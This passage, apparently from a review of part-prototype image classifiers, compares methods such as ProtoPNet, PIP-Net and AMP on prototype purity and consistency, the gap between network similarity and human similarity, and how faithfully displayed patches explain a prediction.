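| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 0.44 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet-50 | 0.63 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.92 |

With the same type of backbone, PIP-Net has much higher purity than the other methods, which fits its aim of giving matching patches the same prototype. But changing PIP-Net's backbone raises purity by 0.29, more than the difference between PIP-Net and ProtoPNet. Accuracy is a poor guide to purity. In this comparison, ProtoPool is more accurate than PIP-Net with a ResNet-50 (85.5% against 82.0%) but has only a little more than half the purity.

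The 2025 evaluation by Schlinge and colleagues is less favourable. They found low consistency on CUB for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, with PIP-Net slightly ahead. A person could often guess what a prototype stood for from a single photograph, but comparing that photograph with the nearest training example showed that the prototype also responded to other things. ProtoPool's prototypes fell on the background most and ProtoPNet's least.

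Part of the contrast comes from the measure. Schlinge and colleagues adapted the consistency score by averaging, for each prototype, the shares of test photographs in which it covers each part. The average makes most sense if it includes only parts that the prototype covers at least once, since averaging over all 15 parts would reward prototypes that cover large areas. Suppose a prototype covers only the throat in nine photographs out of ten and only the tail in the tenth. Its most frequent part has a share of 0.9, but the average is (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. If it covered the tail just once in a thousand photographs and the throat in the rest, the average would still be 0.5. A prototype can therefore score low even if it almost always covers the same part.

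The training conditions also put PIP-Net at a disadvantage. Schlinge and colleagues gave every design a 7 by 7 grid, whereas PIP-Net originally used 28 by 28, so each cell covered an area 16 times as large and could more easily contain several parts. Accuracy on CUB was only 67% to 74%, which they expected because they were testing whether the claimed properties hold when training is not ideal.

PIP-Net did clearly better when Schlinge and colleagues altered the photographs slightly, changing brightness, contrast and colour and adding noise, blur and compression all at once. Its prototypes moved least and had the smallest changes in score, as expected, since PIP-Net is trained on altered photographs. ProtoPNet was more sensitive to the alterations on a dataset of ten kinds of animal than on CUB's 200 species. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that the easier task lets it rely on simpler features.

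Turbé and colleagues avoided the problem of rough labels by using FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds in which the exact outline of every part is known. On this dataset, PIP-Net's prototypes were highly consistent, more so than those of the team's own model, ProtoFM, which scored 0.65. But PIP-Net scored zero on a test of whether explanations identify the parts that distinguish one class from another. A prototype can consistently match a part that doesn't help tell the classes apart, such as the beak when the species differ only in their tails.

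Their tests of ProtoFM's components also show that accuracy depends little on consistency. Removing a loss term that ties prototype assignments to similarities in the backbone lowered consistency from 0.65 to 0.37, while accuracy rose slightly from 95.8% to 96.0%.

### Prototypes that mix several things

Michalski and colleagues show an inconsistent PIP-Net prototype whose top patches include throats and heads of different colours. Their method, YoursProtoP, looks for such prototypes by comparing the representations of a prototype's patches and checking for two separate groups, each with at least two patches that all resemble one another. The less alike the two groups are, the higher the method ranks the prototype for splitting.

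A user then sorts the patches into concept A, concept B or neither. YoursProtoP copies the prototype's channel, trains the original to respond to A and the copy to respond to B, and leaves the other channels alone. PIP-Net's softmax makes this fairly simple because the channel values on each patch must sum to 1. Suppose the prototype has a value of 0.9 on a patch and all other channels together have 0.1. After copying, the proportions are 9 to 9 to 1, so the original and the copy each have a value of 0.47. If the user sorted the patch into concept A, the loss is the negative logarithm of the original's value, or 0.75. Raising that value lowers the loss, and most of the increase comes out of the copy's value. On patches in neither group, another loss term pushes both channels below about 0.1.

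Michalski and colleagues tested this with 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets. Each person saw the ten prototypes the program had ranked as most mixed.

| Dataset | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Split prototypes judged more consistent | Agreement between users on sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Stanford Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

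The first column shows that the program finds prototypes that people also regard as mixed. We can't use it to estimate how common mixed prototypes are, because the program had picked out the worst ones. The second column is weaker evidence, since participants judged the results of their own sorting and the study had no comparison such as a random split.

On CUB, the ten selected prototypes had an average purity of 0.84 before splitting and 0.90 afterwards. Before splitting, people called more than nine in ten of these prototypes inconsistent, even though on average more than eight of the ten patches contained the same body part. A purity of 0.84 was therefore not enough for people to see one thing, perhaps because they noticed the exceptions, or differences in colour and pattern that the part labels don't record.

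On pets, two people looking at the same patches often divided them differently. Michalski and colleagues suggest that these prototypes contained more than two concepts, which made it hard to sort the patches into two groups. The disagreement also means there may be no single correct answer to what such a prototype stands for.

Splitting was quick, taking six to ten minutes for about a hundred decisions. Splitting ten prototypes left accuracy on CUB at 84.3%, but on FunnyBirds, which involved many more splits, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. Repairing a whole network this way could therefore reduce accuracy more than repairing only its worst prototypes.

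### Several prototypes for one thing

Purity cannot detect when several prototypes match the same thing, because it scores each prototype separately. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a species for which six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes match nearly identical wing patterns. All six could have a purity of 1, and a reader may mistake one piece of evidence, counted six times, for six separate pieces.

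Schlinge and colleagues measured a similar tendency. ProtoPNet's prototypes tended to match nearby places in the same photograph, and their vectors were close together. ProtoPool behaved much the same way, while PIP-Net's prototypes almost always matched different places.

ProtoPNet's loss does nothing to prevent several prototypes for one species from converging on the same feature, because its clustering term needs only one close match per photograph. If a wing pattern is the surest sign of the species, every prototype that moves towards it can help the classification, while one that moves towards the less distinctive legs may contribute little.

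*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation based on neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling even after a network classifies every training image correctly, because it reaches zero only when the right class has a probability of 100%. Further training therefore pulls each class's representations towards their mean and pushes the means of different classes apart. In the limit, all images of a class have the same representation, and the class means, measured from their common centre, are at equal angles to one another (120 degrees for three classes).

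If the same happens to patches, the prototypes can no longer distinguish one part from another. Suppose a species' beak patches lie at (1, 3) and its wing patches at (3, 1), with one prototype on each, so the prototypes are 2.83 apart. If training pulls the patches 90% of the way to their mean, they end up at (1.9, 2.1) and (2.1, 1.9), and prototypes that follow them are only 0.28 apart. At full collapse, both prototypes are at (2, 2).

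Jia and colleagues call the resulting redundancy "a geometric inevitability". That goes too far, because Papyan, Han and Donoho described the representations of whole images, and patches can differ even when their averages are identical. If every photograph of the species contains one beak patch at (1, 3) and one wing patch at (3, 1), the average is always (2, 2). The averages have collapsed completely, but the beak and wing patches are still far apart. Neural collapse explains why training for accuracy does nothing to preserve differences within a class and may remove them, but it doesn't show that training must remove them.

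### Keeping prototypes apart

Several designs from 2026 build separation into the network. Jia and colleagues' AMP gives each class up to ten prototypes of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Two such vectors are always 1.41 apart, so they cannot merge. Earlier designs penalised similar prototypes, but the classification loss could outweigh the penalty. AMP instead restores the right angles after every training step. It also learns a weight for each prototype and sets the weights of unneeded prototypes to exactly zero. Most CUB photographs have three active prototypes.

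AMP scored 76.8 out of 100 for consistency on CUB, against 56.0 for ProtoPNet. The right angles account for a little over half of this gain, since a version without them scored 65.0. They also raised accuracy from 85.2% to 88.4%, though they make training more complicated. Jia and colleagues report similar gains in consistency on Stanford Cars, but these are hard to interpret because, according to Schlinge and colleagues and Carretero and colleagues, the dataset has no part labels, and the main text of the AMP paper doesn't explain what was used instead.

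Stability improved less, from 42.0 for ProtoPNet to 49.2 for AMP, the best result in the comparison. On the usual definition, AMP's score means that noise changes the parts a prototype covers in about half of all cases.

Prototypes at right angles to each other can still match the same patch. For example, a patch at (2, 2) responds equally to the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and may be the highest-scoring patch for both. OPAL's prototypes are fixed at right angles, but they became more redundant when Carretero and colleagues removed the softmax that makes channels compete for each patch. The version without the softmax was 0.4 points more accurate on pets and 0.3 points more accurate on dogs, but 3.6 points less accurate on CUB.

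Lin and Wright's DAPL separates the prototypes earlier in the computation. It has ten attention heads, each of which supplies the features for only one of a species' ten prototypes. An optional loss term penalises prototypes for responding too much to the background. This term requires an outline of the bird in every training photograph, which adds to the labelling work.

### Different vectors and nameable parts

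For a single patch, AMP's basic score depends on the space that a class's prototypes span, not on the directions of the individual prototypes. Suppose one prototype points along a "beak" axis and another along a "wing" axis, and a patch lies at (3, 4). With equal weights, the score is the sum of the squared coordinates, 9 + 16 = 25. If we rotate both prototypes by 45 degrees, the patch's coordinates along them become 4.95 and 0.71, and the score is still 25. The rotated prototypes are still at right angles, but each now mixes beak and wing.

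Jia and colleagues recognise this problem and add two loss terms, one that makes each prototype respond to a small area and one that discourages prototypes from responding to the same area. Removing the first lowered consistency on CUB from 76.8 to 73.2, and removing the second lowered it to 74.6. Together, the terms favour prototypes that match small, separate areas, which should make each one easier to name, but neither term includes information about what people call a part.

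Lin and Wright scored coverage and diversity separately. Their coverage score is the harmonic mean of the share of prototypes that land on at least one labelled part and the share of labelled parts that at least one prototype lands on. If six of a species' ten prototypes land on a part, and together they land on nine of the 15 parts, both shares are 0.6 and so is coverage. Their diversity score falls when prototypes on the same part overlap, or when most prototypes land on a few parts.

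| Design | Accuracy on CUB | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.1% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.4% | 0.594 | 0.184 |
| PixPNet | 76.7% | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL | 81.6% | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL with background penalty | 81.7% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

PixPNet, which ties its prototypes more closely to particular pixels, has the most diverse prototypes but the lowest coverage, meaning that its prototypes differ from one another but match the labelled parts poorly. ProtoPShare, which merges similar prototypes after training, has good coverage but low diversity. Reporting only one of the two scores could make either network look successful.

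DAPL with the background penalty does well on both diversity and coverage. But nearly all of its improvement over ProtoPShare is in diversity, and its coverage is only 0.002 higher. So forcing prototypes to be diverse doesn't necessarily pull them away from named parts, but there is little evidence here that it leads them to more of those parts. Unlike consistency, coverage also doesn't test whether a prototype stays on the same part from one photograph to the next.

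Part labels only approximate what people can recognise. Only one of these three remedies was tested in a study with people, and that study did not measure whether they could recognise what each region shows. Jia and colleagues had 50 participants rate explanations from AMP, ProtoPNet and an intermediate design, TesNet. Participants rated AMP best for showing distinct regions, giving enough evidence and leaving out clutter. However, people can rate two regions as distinct without being able to say what either one shows.

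## Whether closeness in the network's space matches likeness to a person

A prototype may match the throat in every photograph for a reason that no viewer would guess. Chen and colleagues wanted ProtoPNet to explain its decisions as people do. If a birdwatcher says that a head looks like a clay-colored sparrow's, other people understand because they judge likeness in much the same way, but ProtoPNet calculates likeness from distance in latent space.

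Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that a prototype-based explanation works only if patches are close in latent space exactly when a person sees them as similar. They call the mismatch between the two kinds of similarity a semantic gap.

Suppose a backbone represents each patch by two numbers, one for how dotted it is and one for how green. Training has scaled greenness down to a tenth of how strongly a person would see it, because dots are more useful for telling the species apart. The prototype is a green patch with dots.

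| Patch | Dots and green, as a person sees them | Representation | Squared distance to the prototype | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype: green with dots | (3, 3) | (3, 0.3) | | |
| Brown with dots | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.09 | 2.49 |
| Green without dots | (0, 3) | (0, 0.3) | 9 | 0.11 |

A person who goes by colour would expect a green, dotted prototype to match a plain green patch, but the network can give a dotted brown patch a far higher score. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) show a real case in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*. A prototype from the spotted catbird, a green bird, matched a patch of a different colour on another species, and their tests indicated that the match depended on the dotted pattern rather than the hue.

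A viewer could find the dots by looking harder, but other properties, such as the traces that image compression leaves in a photograph, are almost invisible.

### Noise that moves a match

Hoffmann and colleagues first tested whether patches that ProtoPNet finds similar always look similar to a person. They trained ProtoPNets on CUB and selected photographs that the networks classified correctly. For each photograph, they chose a prototype that matched in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. An algorithm then adjusted the pixels in 40 small steps to lower the prototype's similarity there and raise it elsewhere, such as on the belly. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice.

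In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's belly, with a higher similarity than it had previously shown for the head. The network still classified the species correctly.

Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this works by trying to move the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photographs. At least one moved in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34. The rate for a single prototype may be lower, and a move to any other patch counted, whether or not the new match looked absurd.

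Training the networks on similarly altered photographs cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 points, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

Someone has to compute this kind of noise for a particular network and photograph, so it doesn't arise by chance. The experiment therefore shows that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee visible likeness, but not how often such mismatches occur in ordinary use.

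### Compression as a hidden clue

The second experiment tested the other direction, using a disturbance that does occur in practice. JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, and leaves faint traces. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random, heavily compressed all photographs of those species, and trained new ProtoPNets on the mixture. They then tested the networks on photographs compressed in the same way and on the originals.

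| Backbone | Ordinary ProtoPNet | Trained on the mixture, tested with the same compression | Trained on the mixture, tested on originals | Trained with random compression, tested on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

With the traces present, the networks did better than ordinary ProtoPNets, probably because the traces reveal which half of the species a bird belongs to. Without the traces, accuracy fell below 50%. Photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so the loss came from the species whose photographs had changed. If the networks did equally well on both halves with the traces present, their accuracy on the changed species fell from about 80% to between 9% and 18%.

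The similarity scores changed too. In the examples, the prototype that best matched the compressed photograph scored much lower on the original, although the two photographs look almost identical. Different prototypes also ranked highest, so the scores had not all changed in proportion. The explanation for a compressed photograph would show a person a plausible match between two patches of bird, with no sign that compression had affected it.

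Hoffmann and colleagues planted this clue on purpose, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary ProtoPNets rely on compression. But a dataset gathered from several sources could easily contain such a clue by accident. The fix is simple if the designer knows about the problem. Compressing each training photograph with a probability of 50%, whatever its species, made the scores steadier and left accuracy on the originals within 2 points of an ordinary ProtoPNet's. But a designer who doesn't suspect compression has no reason to do this, and inspecting the prototypes doesn't reveal the problem.

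### Clear pictures that mislead

*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) reports another mismatch, in a network that uses a decoder to turn its prototypes into pictures, like the 2017 design by Li and colleagues. The network uses four prototypes to separate handwritten zeros from all other digits with 99.83% accuracy. One prototype decodes to a clear 0, and the twelve test images closest to it are all zeros. Yet the last layer's weights, converted into percentages, assign this prototype 66% to the class "others".

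In this case, the images close to the prototype in latent space do look like it. But a prototype that looks like a 0 doesn't have to count as evidence for 0. The last layer adds up weighted distances to all four prototypes, so the other three can outweigh one that counts against 0, and the network still classifies the zeros correctly. A person has to check the weights to discover this, because the pictures don't show it. ProtoPNet is less prone to this problem because each of its prototypes starts with a positive weight for its own class.

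In a version of the same study's model for all ten digits, the researchers replaced the learned prototypes with random vectors, froze them, and trained the rest of the network. They report comparable accuracy, and the random vectors decoded to sharply defined pictures. The encoder and decoder had apparently arranged the digits around the random vectors. A sharp picture is therefore weak evidence that the prototype itself learned anything, at least on images as simple as these.

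In *Birds look like cars*, an adversarial analysis, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) deliberately tried to make prototype networks misleading. They showed that a bird classifier can still be about 85% accurate when all its prototypes come from photographs of cars. Some of the matches shared a colour or a rough shape, and others had no obvious likeness. They also found that someone who controls the training can make a network change its answer for a hidden reason while its explanation still looks plausible.

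Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". The car experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes mean anything to a person. It doesn't show that prototypes are equally uninformative in a network trained without any attempt to mislead. Baniecki and Biecek also argue, reasonably, that viewers tend to look for a likeness between two patches and can often find one, even between a black wing and a black car door.

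### Training the network to ignore what people ignore

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues knew of Hoffmann's results and claimed that their network, PIP-Net, closes the semantic gap, which they blamed on training that uses only class labels. Before PIP-Net learns the classes, it learns to give two altered views of a patch the same prototype. The researchers chose alterations that keep the views similar to the human eye, so the training draws on human judgement.

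PIP-Net's training directly addresses one direction of the argument, since patches that look alike to a person should end up with the same prototype. Schlinge and colleagues found that PIP-Net's prototypes moved least under slight alterations, which supports this. But the training covers only the alterations its designers chose. Random compression is the same kind of remedy and has the same limit.

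PIP-Net's first training step compares two views of the same photograph, which does more to give similar patches the same prototype than to keep dissimilar patches apart. Patches from different photographs can still share a prototype even though they look different. PIP-Net's purity scores suggest that this step achieves little on its own.

| Network | Backbone | Purity on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 0.44 |
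| PIP-Net, first step only | ResNet-50 | 0.29 |
| PIP-Net, fully trained | ResNet-50 | 0.63 |
| PIP-Net, first step only | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.61 |
| PIP-Net, fully trained | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.92 |

With the same type of backbone, PIP-Net's first step alone gives lower purity than ProtoPNet, and most of the final purity appears only after PIP-Net also learns from class labels. This doesn't fit well with the idea that class labels are the main cause of the gap. Purity may be low after the first step because many prototypes match things such as sky and leaves, which have no part label, and learning to classify birds may then remove these prototypes. The two steps together give clearly higher purity than either ProtoPNet or the first step alone, though purity doesn't show which property of a part produced the match.

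Results on unfamiliar images are mixed too. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues trained PIP-Net on cats and dogs and set a threshold that accepted 95% of pet photographs as familiar. Only 12.9% of bird photographs passed it. When Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets on skin lesions and bone X-rays, the networks accepted about 65% of bird photographs on average, even though a bird looks nothing like either to a person.

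### Showing more examples

When a prototype is illustrated with a single patch, a viewer cannot tell whether colour, shape or something else produced the match. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore illustrates each prototype with several training patches, so that a viewer can look for what they share. If the patches show wings, heads and tails in the same shade of blue, the match probably depends on that shade.

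They also changed how similarity is calculated, by turning each prototype from a point into a ball with a centre and a radius. Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score, so all training patches inside it illustrate the prototype equally well. With a radius of 1, for example, patches at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.5 from the centre both score 0.69, whereas ProtoPNet would give them 2.40 and 1.10. A patch outside the ball, at a squared distance of 4, scores 0.22 in both designs.

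The results depend on the radius of each prototype's ball. In a version built on ProtoPool, a starting radius of 4 left only about 61 of 202 prototypes with any training patch inside, and removing the empty ones lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. A starting radius of 4.5 left 188 with patches inside and kept accuracy at 85.2%. Ma and colleagues warn that too large a ball includes patches with too many different meanings.

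In one study, researchers showed people explanations for the two species that a network rated most likely and asked which one it had predicted. People chose correctly 62.1% of the time with several examples per prototype and 51.5% with ProtoPNet's single examples, where guessing gives 50%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.003). The researchers didn't ask people which property the network was using.

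One of the paper's examples suggests why the extra patches help. A ProtoPNet prototype for the male ruby-throated hummingbird shows a red throat, which distinguishes the male from the female. The corresponding prototype in the new network has several patches, which suggest that it represents a grey head and its transition to a white breast, with a throat that may be red or grey. A viewer who saw only one of the patches with a red throat would probably have named the wrong feature. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that viewers still have to work out the meaning for themselves. Adding more patches won't reveal what they have in common if it is invisible, as compression traces are.

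### Naming the property behind a match

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues measure how much each visual property matters to a match with a prototype, so viewers don't have to infer it. They alter a photograph's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture, one at a time, and record how far the similarity to the prototype falls at the same location. If a similarity score of 3.0 drops to 2.9 when the hue changes and to 1.2 when the texture is smoother, hue has an importance of 0.1 and texture 1.8. They set the strength of each alteration so that all five change the network's representations by the same amount on average, which makes the importance scores comparable. To describe a prototype in general, they average its importance scores over the training photographs, giving more weight to those that match it well.

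Some of the results contradict what a viewer would assume. For one prototype that seems to show webbed feet, hue matters most and shape very little, and the photographs of other species that match it best show red feet. Another prototype seems to show a red eye, but its best matches include black-eyed birds with dark and light stripes around the eye. These results are stronger evidence than a viewer's impression of the patches because Nauta, Jutte and colleagues changed the input and observed the effect.

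The method can test only the properties that someone thought of. It might also mislabel a hidden clue. Smoothing a photograph to reduce its texture would probably remove compression traces too, so a ProtoPNet that relied on those traces might appear to rely on feather texture. Some prototypes also matched different photographs for different reasons, such as hue in one and texture in another, so a single description would not fit them.

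The paper's statistical check is hard to accept as reported. It treats very small p-values from a t-test as confirming that scores from the training and test photographs do not differ, but small p-values in such a test are evidence that they do.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype models, says it is still unclear whether a similarity score reflects colour or shape. It recommends controlled changes like those Nauta, Jutte and colleagues made, and it cautions against having a vision-language model describe the prototypes, because the description may not reflect what the classifier uses. It leaves similarity measures that agree with human judgement to future research.

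### Whether other networks are just as fragile

Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that tiny changes to the input can mislead deep networks of all kinds. When they designed noise within the same limit to alter the predictions of their own ProtoPNets, accuracy fell to 0%, so the explanations were no more fragile than the predictions. Baniecki and Biecek point out that researchers have manipulated post-hoc explanations, such as heat maps, in similar ways. Fragility is therefore no reason to prefer an ordinary network with a heat map to a network with prototypes.

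The noise experiment counts against the claim that prototypes make a network readable. An ordinary classifier gives only an answer, whereas ProtoPNet also gives a comparison that a person is supposed to follow. In the experiment, the network computed a high similarity between the head prototype and the belly. The score accurately reflected that computation, but a person could not make sense of it because nothing visible connects the two patches.

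Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models as a safer alternative. These networks first predict features that people have labelled in advance, such as "red throat", and then use those predictions to choose the class. The labels give each unit an intended meaning, which a learned prototype lacks, but somebody has to supply them. Baniecki and Biecek argue on general grounds that these models are more secure, but they did not test this.

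When nobody has tampered with the photographs, the webbed feet are a bigger worry than the noise. A birdwatcher who sees a head matched to a belly can immediately see the error. But if the network matches red feet by their colour and the birdwatcher assumes it matched the webbing, both pictures look right, and someone would have to change the colour to discover the mistake.

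## Whether the patches and prototypes shown are what decided the output

The similarity scores produce the output, but a user sees boxes on photographs, usually only for the few prototypes with the highest scores. Even if a birdwatcher knows that a match depends on red feet, the explanation can still mislead if the box marks the wrong pixels or if matches that weren't shown changed the output.

### How a box can mark the wrong pixels

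ProtoPNet draws its box by enlarging a 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph, interpolating between the cells, and enclosing the highest 5% of pixels. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, those pixels would fill a square about 50 pixels wide. The box is less precise than it looks, because all its detail comes from 49 numbers. If two cells in opposite corners match almost equally well, the box around both covers nearly the whole photograph.

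A more serious problem is that the vector in a cell depends on more than the pixels beneath it. The pixels that can affect a vector make up its receptive field. After one layer of filters 3 cells wide, this field is a square 3 pixels wide, and after two layers it is 5 pixels wide. Each time the network halves the grid by merging neighbouring cells, the number of pixels that each later layer adds to the field's width doubles. VGG-19, one of ProtoPNet's original backbones, has five stages with 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4 such layers, and halves the grid at the end of each stage.

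| After stage | Grid | Width of the receptive field in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 by 112 | 6 |
| 2 | 56 by 56 | 16 |
| 3 | 28 by 28 | 52 |
| 4 | 14 by 14 | 124 |
| 5 | 7 by 7 | 268 |

By the last convolutional layer, the receptive field is wider than the photograph. The vector in the central cell can depend on every pixel, and the vector in a corner cell can depend on a square 150 pixels wide, or 45% of the photograph. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) report that a vector can depend on about 70% of the photograph on average for VGG-19, and on 100% for most backbones in earlier part-prototype networks. They ask whether it is fair to show about 5% of a photograph as the source of a score when all of it could have contributed.

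They also point out that ProtoPNet's display method assumes each cell still corresponds to its original place in the photograph. If a backbone swapped the rows and columns of its grid, the highest similarity and the prediction would stay the same, but a box in the top right corner would move to the bottom left. Ordinary backbones do not do this, but the example shows that the box's position depends on an assumption that does not affect the prediction.

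A receptive field shows which pixels can affect a vector, but not how much each one does. Distant pixels might have little effect in practice, but only experiments can show whether that is true.

### Testing the boxes

One test is to delete the pixels in the displayed patch and measure how far the similarity score falls. The score should fall sharply if the patch contains what the prototype responded to. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme and colleagues (2023) used this test to compare the patches ProtoPNet and ProtoTree display with patches from two methods that trace the score back to the pixels. SmoothGrad averages the score's sensitivity to each pixel over several noisy copies of the photograph, and PRP passes the score backwards through the network layer by layer. The patches from these two methods were more faithful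 than the ones ProtoPNet and ProtoTree display.

Xu-Darme and colleagues also compared the patches with outlines of the birds and found that the imprecise boxes can suggest a bias that the network does not have. A user who sees a box on a branch may reject a prototype that actually responds to the bird's foot. The same error can affect purity and consistency scores, which count the labelled body parts inside the matching region. A prototype may score low because the region is misplaced, or score high without having responded to the part inside the region.

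Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested the boxes by changing only the pixels outside them. For each CUB test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the top 10% of pixels. An algorithm then adjusted the rest of the photograph in 40 small steps to lower that similarity. If the match depended only on what was in the box, the similarity would not change.

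The study measured how much the similarity fell, how far the box moved, how many prototypes of other species overtook the original one, and how much accuracy changed. The box's movement is measured as 1 minus the area shared by the old and new boxes as a fraction of the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 pixels overlap by 50, they cover 150 together, so the measure is 1 − 50/150, or about 0.67.

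In one example, the similarity fell by 75% although the pixels in the box were unchanged. Across the test photographs, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable of four designs on every measure except the box's movement. TesNet, which measures similarity by projecting a patch vector onto the prototype, was the least vulnerable. Removing TesNet's special loss terms made little difference, so Sacha and colleagues attribute its lower vulnerability to its similarity measure. ProtoPNet and TesNet were also less vulnerable with a VGG-16 backbone than with a ResNet-34, probably because VGG-16 has a narrower receptive field.

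Hoffmann and colleagues had already made a head prototype match a bird's belly, but they could alter pixels anywhere in the image. Sacha and colleagues show that altering only the surroundings can change a match. Neither this experiment nor the earlier noise experiment measures how much the background contributes to a match in an ordinary image.

### Confining each patch's information

Carmichael and colleagues solve the problem in the backbone. Their network, PixPNet, limits the receptive field so that each vector depends on only part of the photograph, and then displays that receptive field instead of a box from an enlarged grid. They report no loss of accuracy compared with other part-prototype networks, and Lin and Wright found the same on CUB. But PixPNet had the lowest coverage of labelled body parts in Lin and Wright's comparison, so a correctly placed region may not show a part that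 people can name.

Sacha and colleagues keep the backbone and change its training. They pass each training photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the matching region blacked out, and penalise differences between the two similarity maps. They also cover random rectangles of some photographs with grey or noise. Together, these changes made all four designs less vulnerable, and the second pass lengthened training by about 40%. Unlike PixPNet's limit, a penalty does not guarantee that distant pixels have no effect.

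Vision transformers make the problem worse, because self-attention lets every patch collect information from all the others in each block of layers. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much part-based transformers depend on this. They measured accuracy when the network received only the patches of each explained region, with all other patches removed. They then retrained the last layers under the same restriction to see how much accuracy each design could recover. Separately, they painted over a region with the mean colour and measured how much evidence the network still assigned to it.

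| Design | Accuracy on CUB | With regions isolated | After retraining | Evidence left after painting over a region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (transformer version) | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 66.0% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 11.6% |

The first four designs lost at least 32 points of accuracy when their regions were isolated. Some of this loss is expected because these networks had never received isolated regions in training. PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy after retraining, so its regions contain nearly enough information to identify the bird, even though the original network drew much of its information from elsewhere. The painting test, which does not isolate regions, also suggests that these four networks use information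 from outside them. After a region's pixels were painted over, the networks still assigned it at least 66% of its original evidence. SOP lost little because it already encodes its groups of features separately.

Tomczyk and colleagues propose IsoPartFormer, which divides the object into six parts without using part labels and passes each part through the transformer separately. It then compares each part's output with a prototype of the same part for each class. Some species may be recognisable only from two parts together, so the network also processes and scores each of the 15 pairs of parts. The class score is the exact sum of the part and pair scores.

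Isolating the parts lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points on birds, aircraft and cars, compared with the same network with full attention. On CUB, the larger version's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.9%. Painting over a part left 5.9% of its evidence, which must come from the painted area itself because no other part can affect it.

Tomczyk and colleagues then tested whether the contribution each network assigns to a part predicts the effect of removing it. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. IsoPartFormer scored 0.94 and the best rival 0.34. SOP scored only 0.04 even though it leaks little information between regions, so isolation alone does not make the assigned contributions accurate.

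IsoPartFormer does not quite isolate each part from the rest of the image. The network weights each part by its share of the object's area, so the score for a head depends slightly on how much of the body is visible. It also needs an outline of the whole object before it can divide the object into parts, so the surroundings can influence which pixels count as the head. They cannot, however, add evidence to the head's representation.

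The picture of the prototype can be inexact too. Carmichael and colleagues note that several later designs, including ProtoPFormer, skip ProtoPNet's projection step, usually because this improves accuracy. In these designs, the training patch shown for a prototype is only similar to the prototype that the network compares with the input.

### Whether the displayed matches are enough

Even when a box is correctly placed, the displayed matches may not explain the prediction. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, require an explanation to guarantee the prediction. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's representation, such as its similarities to certain prototypes, for which the network gives the same prediction to every image that shares them.

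Their example is a network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes.

| Prototype | Similarity in image 1 | Similarity in image 2 | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

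Image 1 scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. Image 2 scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. If the network displays only its best match, the explanation for both images is a royal beak with a similarity of 8, although the network predicts royal for image 1 and emperor for image 2.

For image 1, adding the next-highest match, the emperor neck patch at 3, is enough to determine the output. In the worst case for royal, the emperor beak and belly also score 3 and the crest scores 0, and royal still wins 95 to 81.

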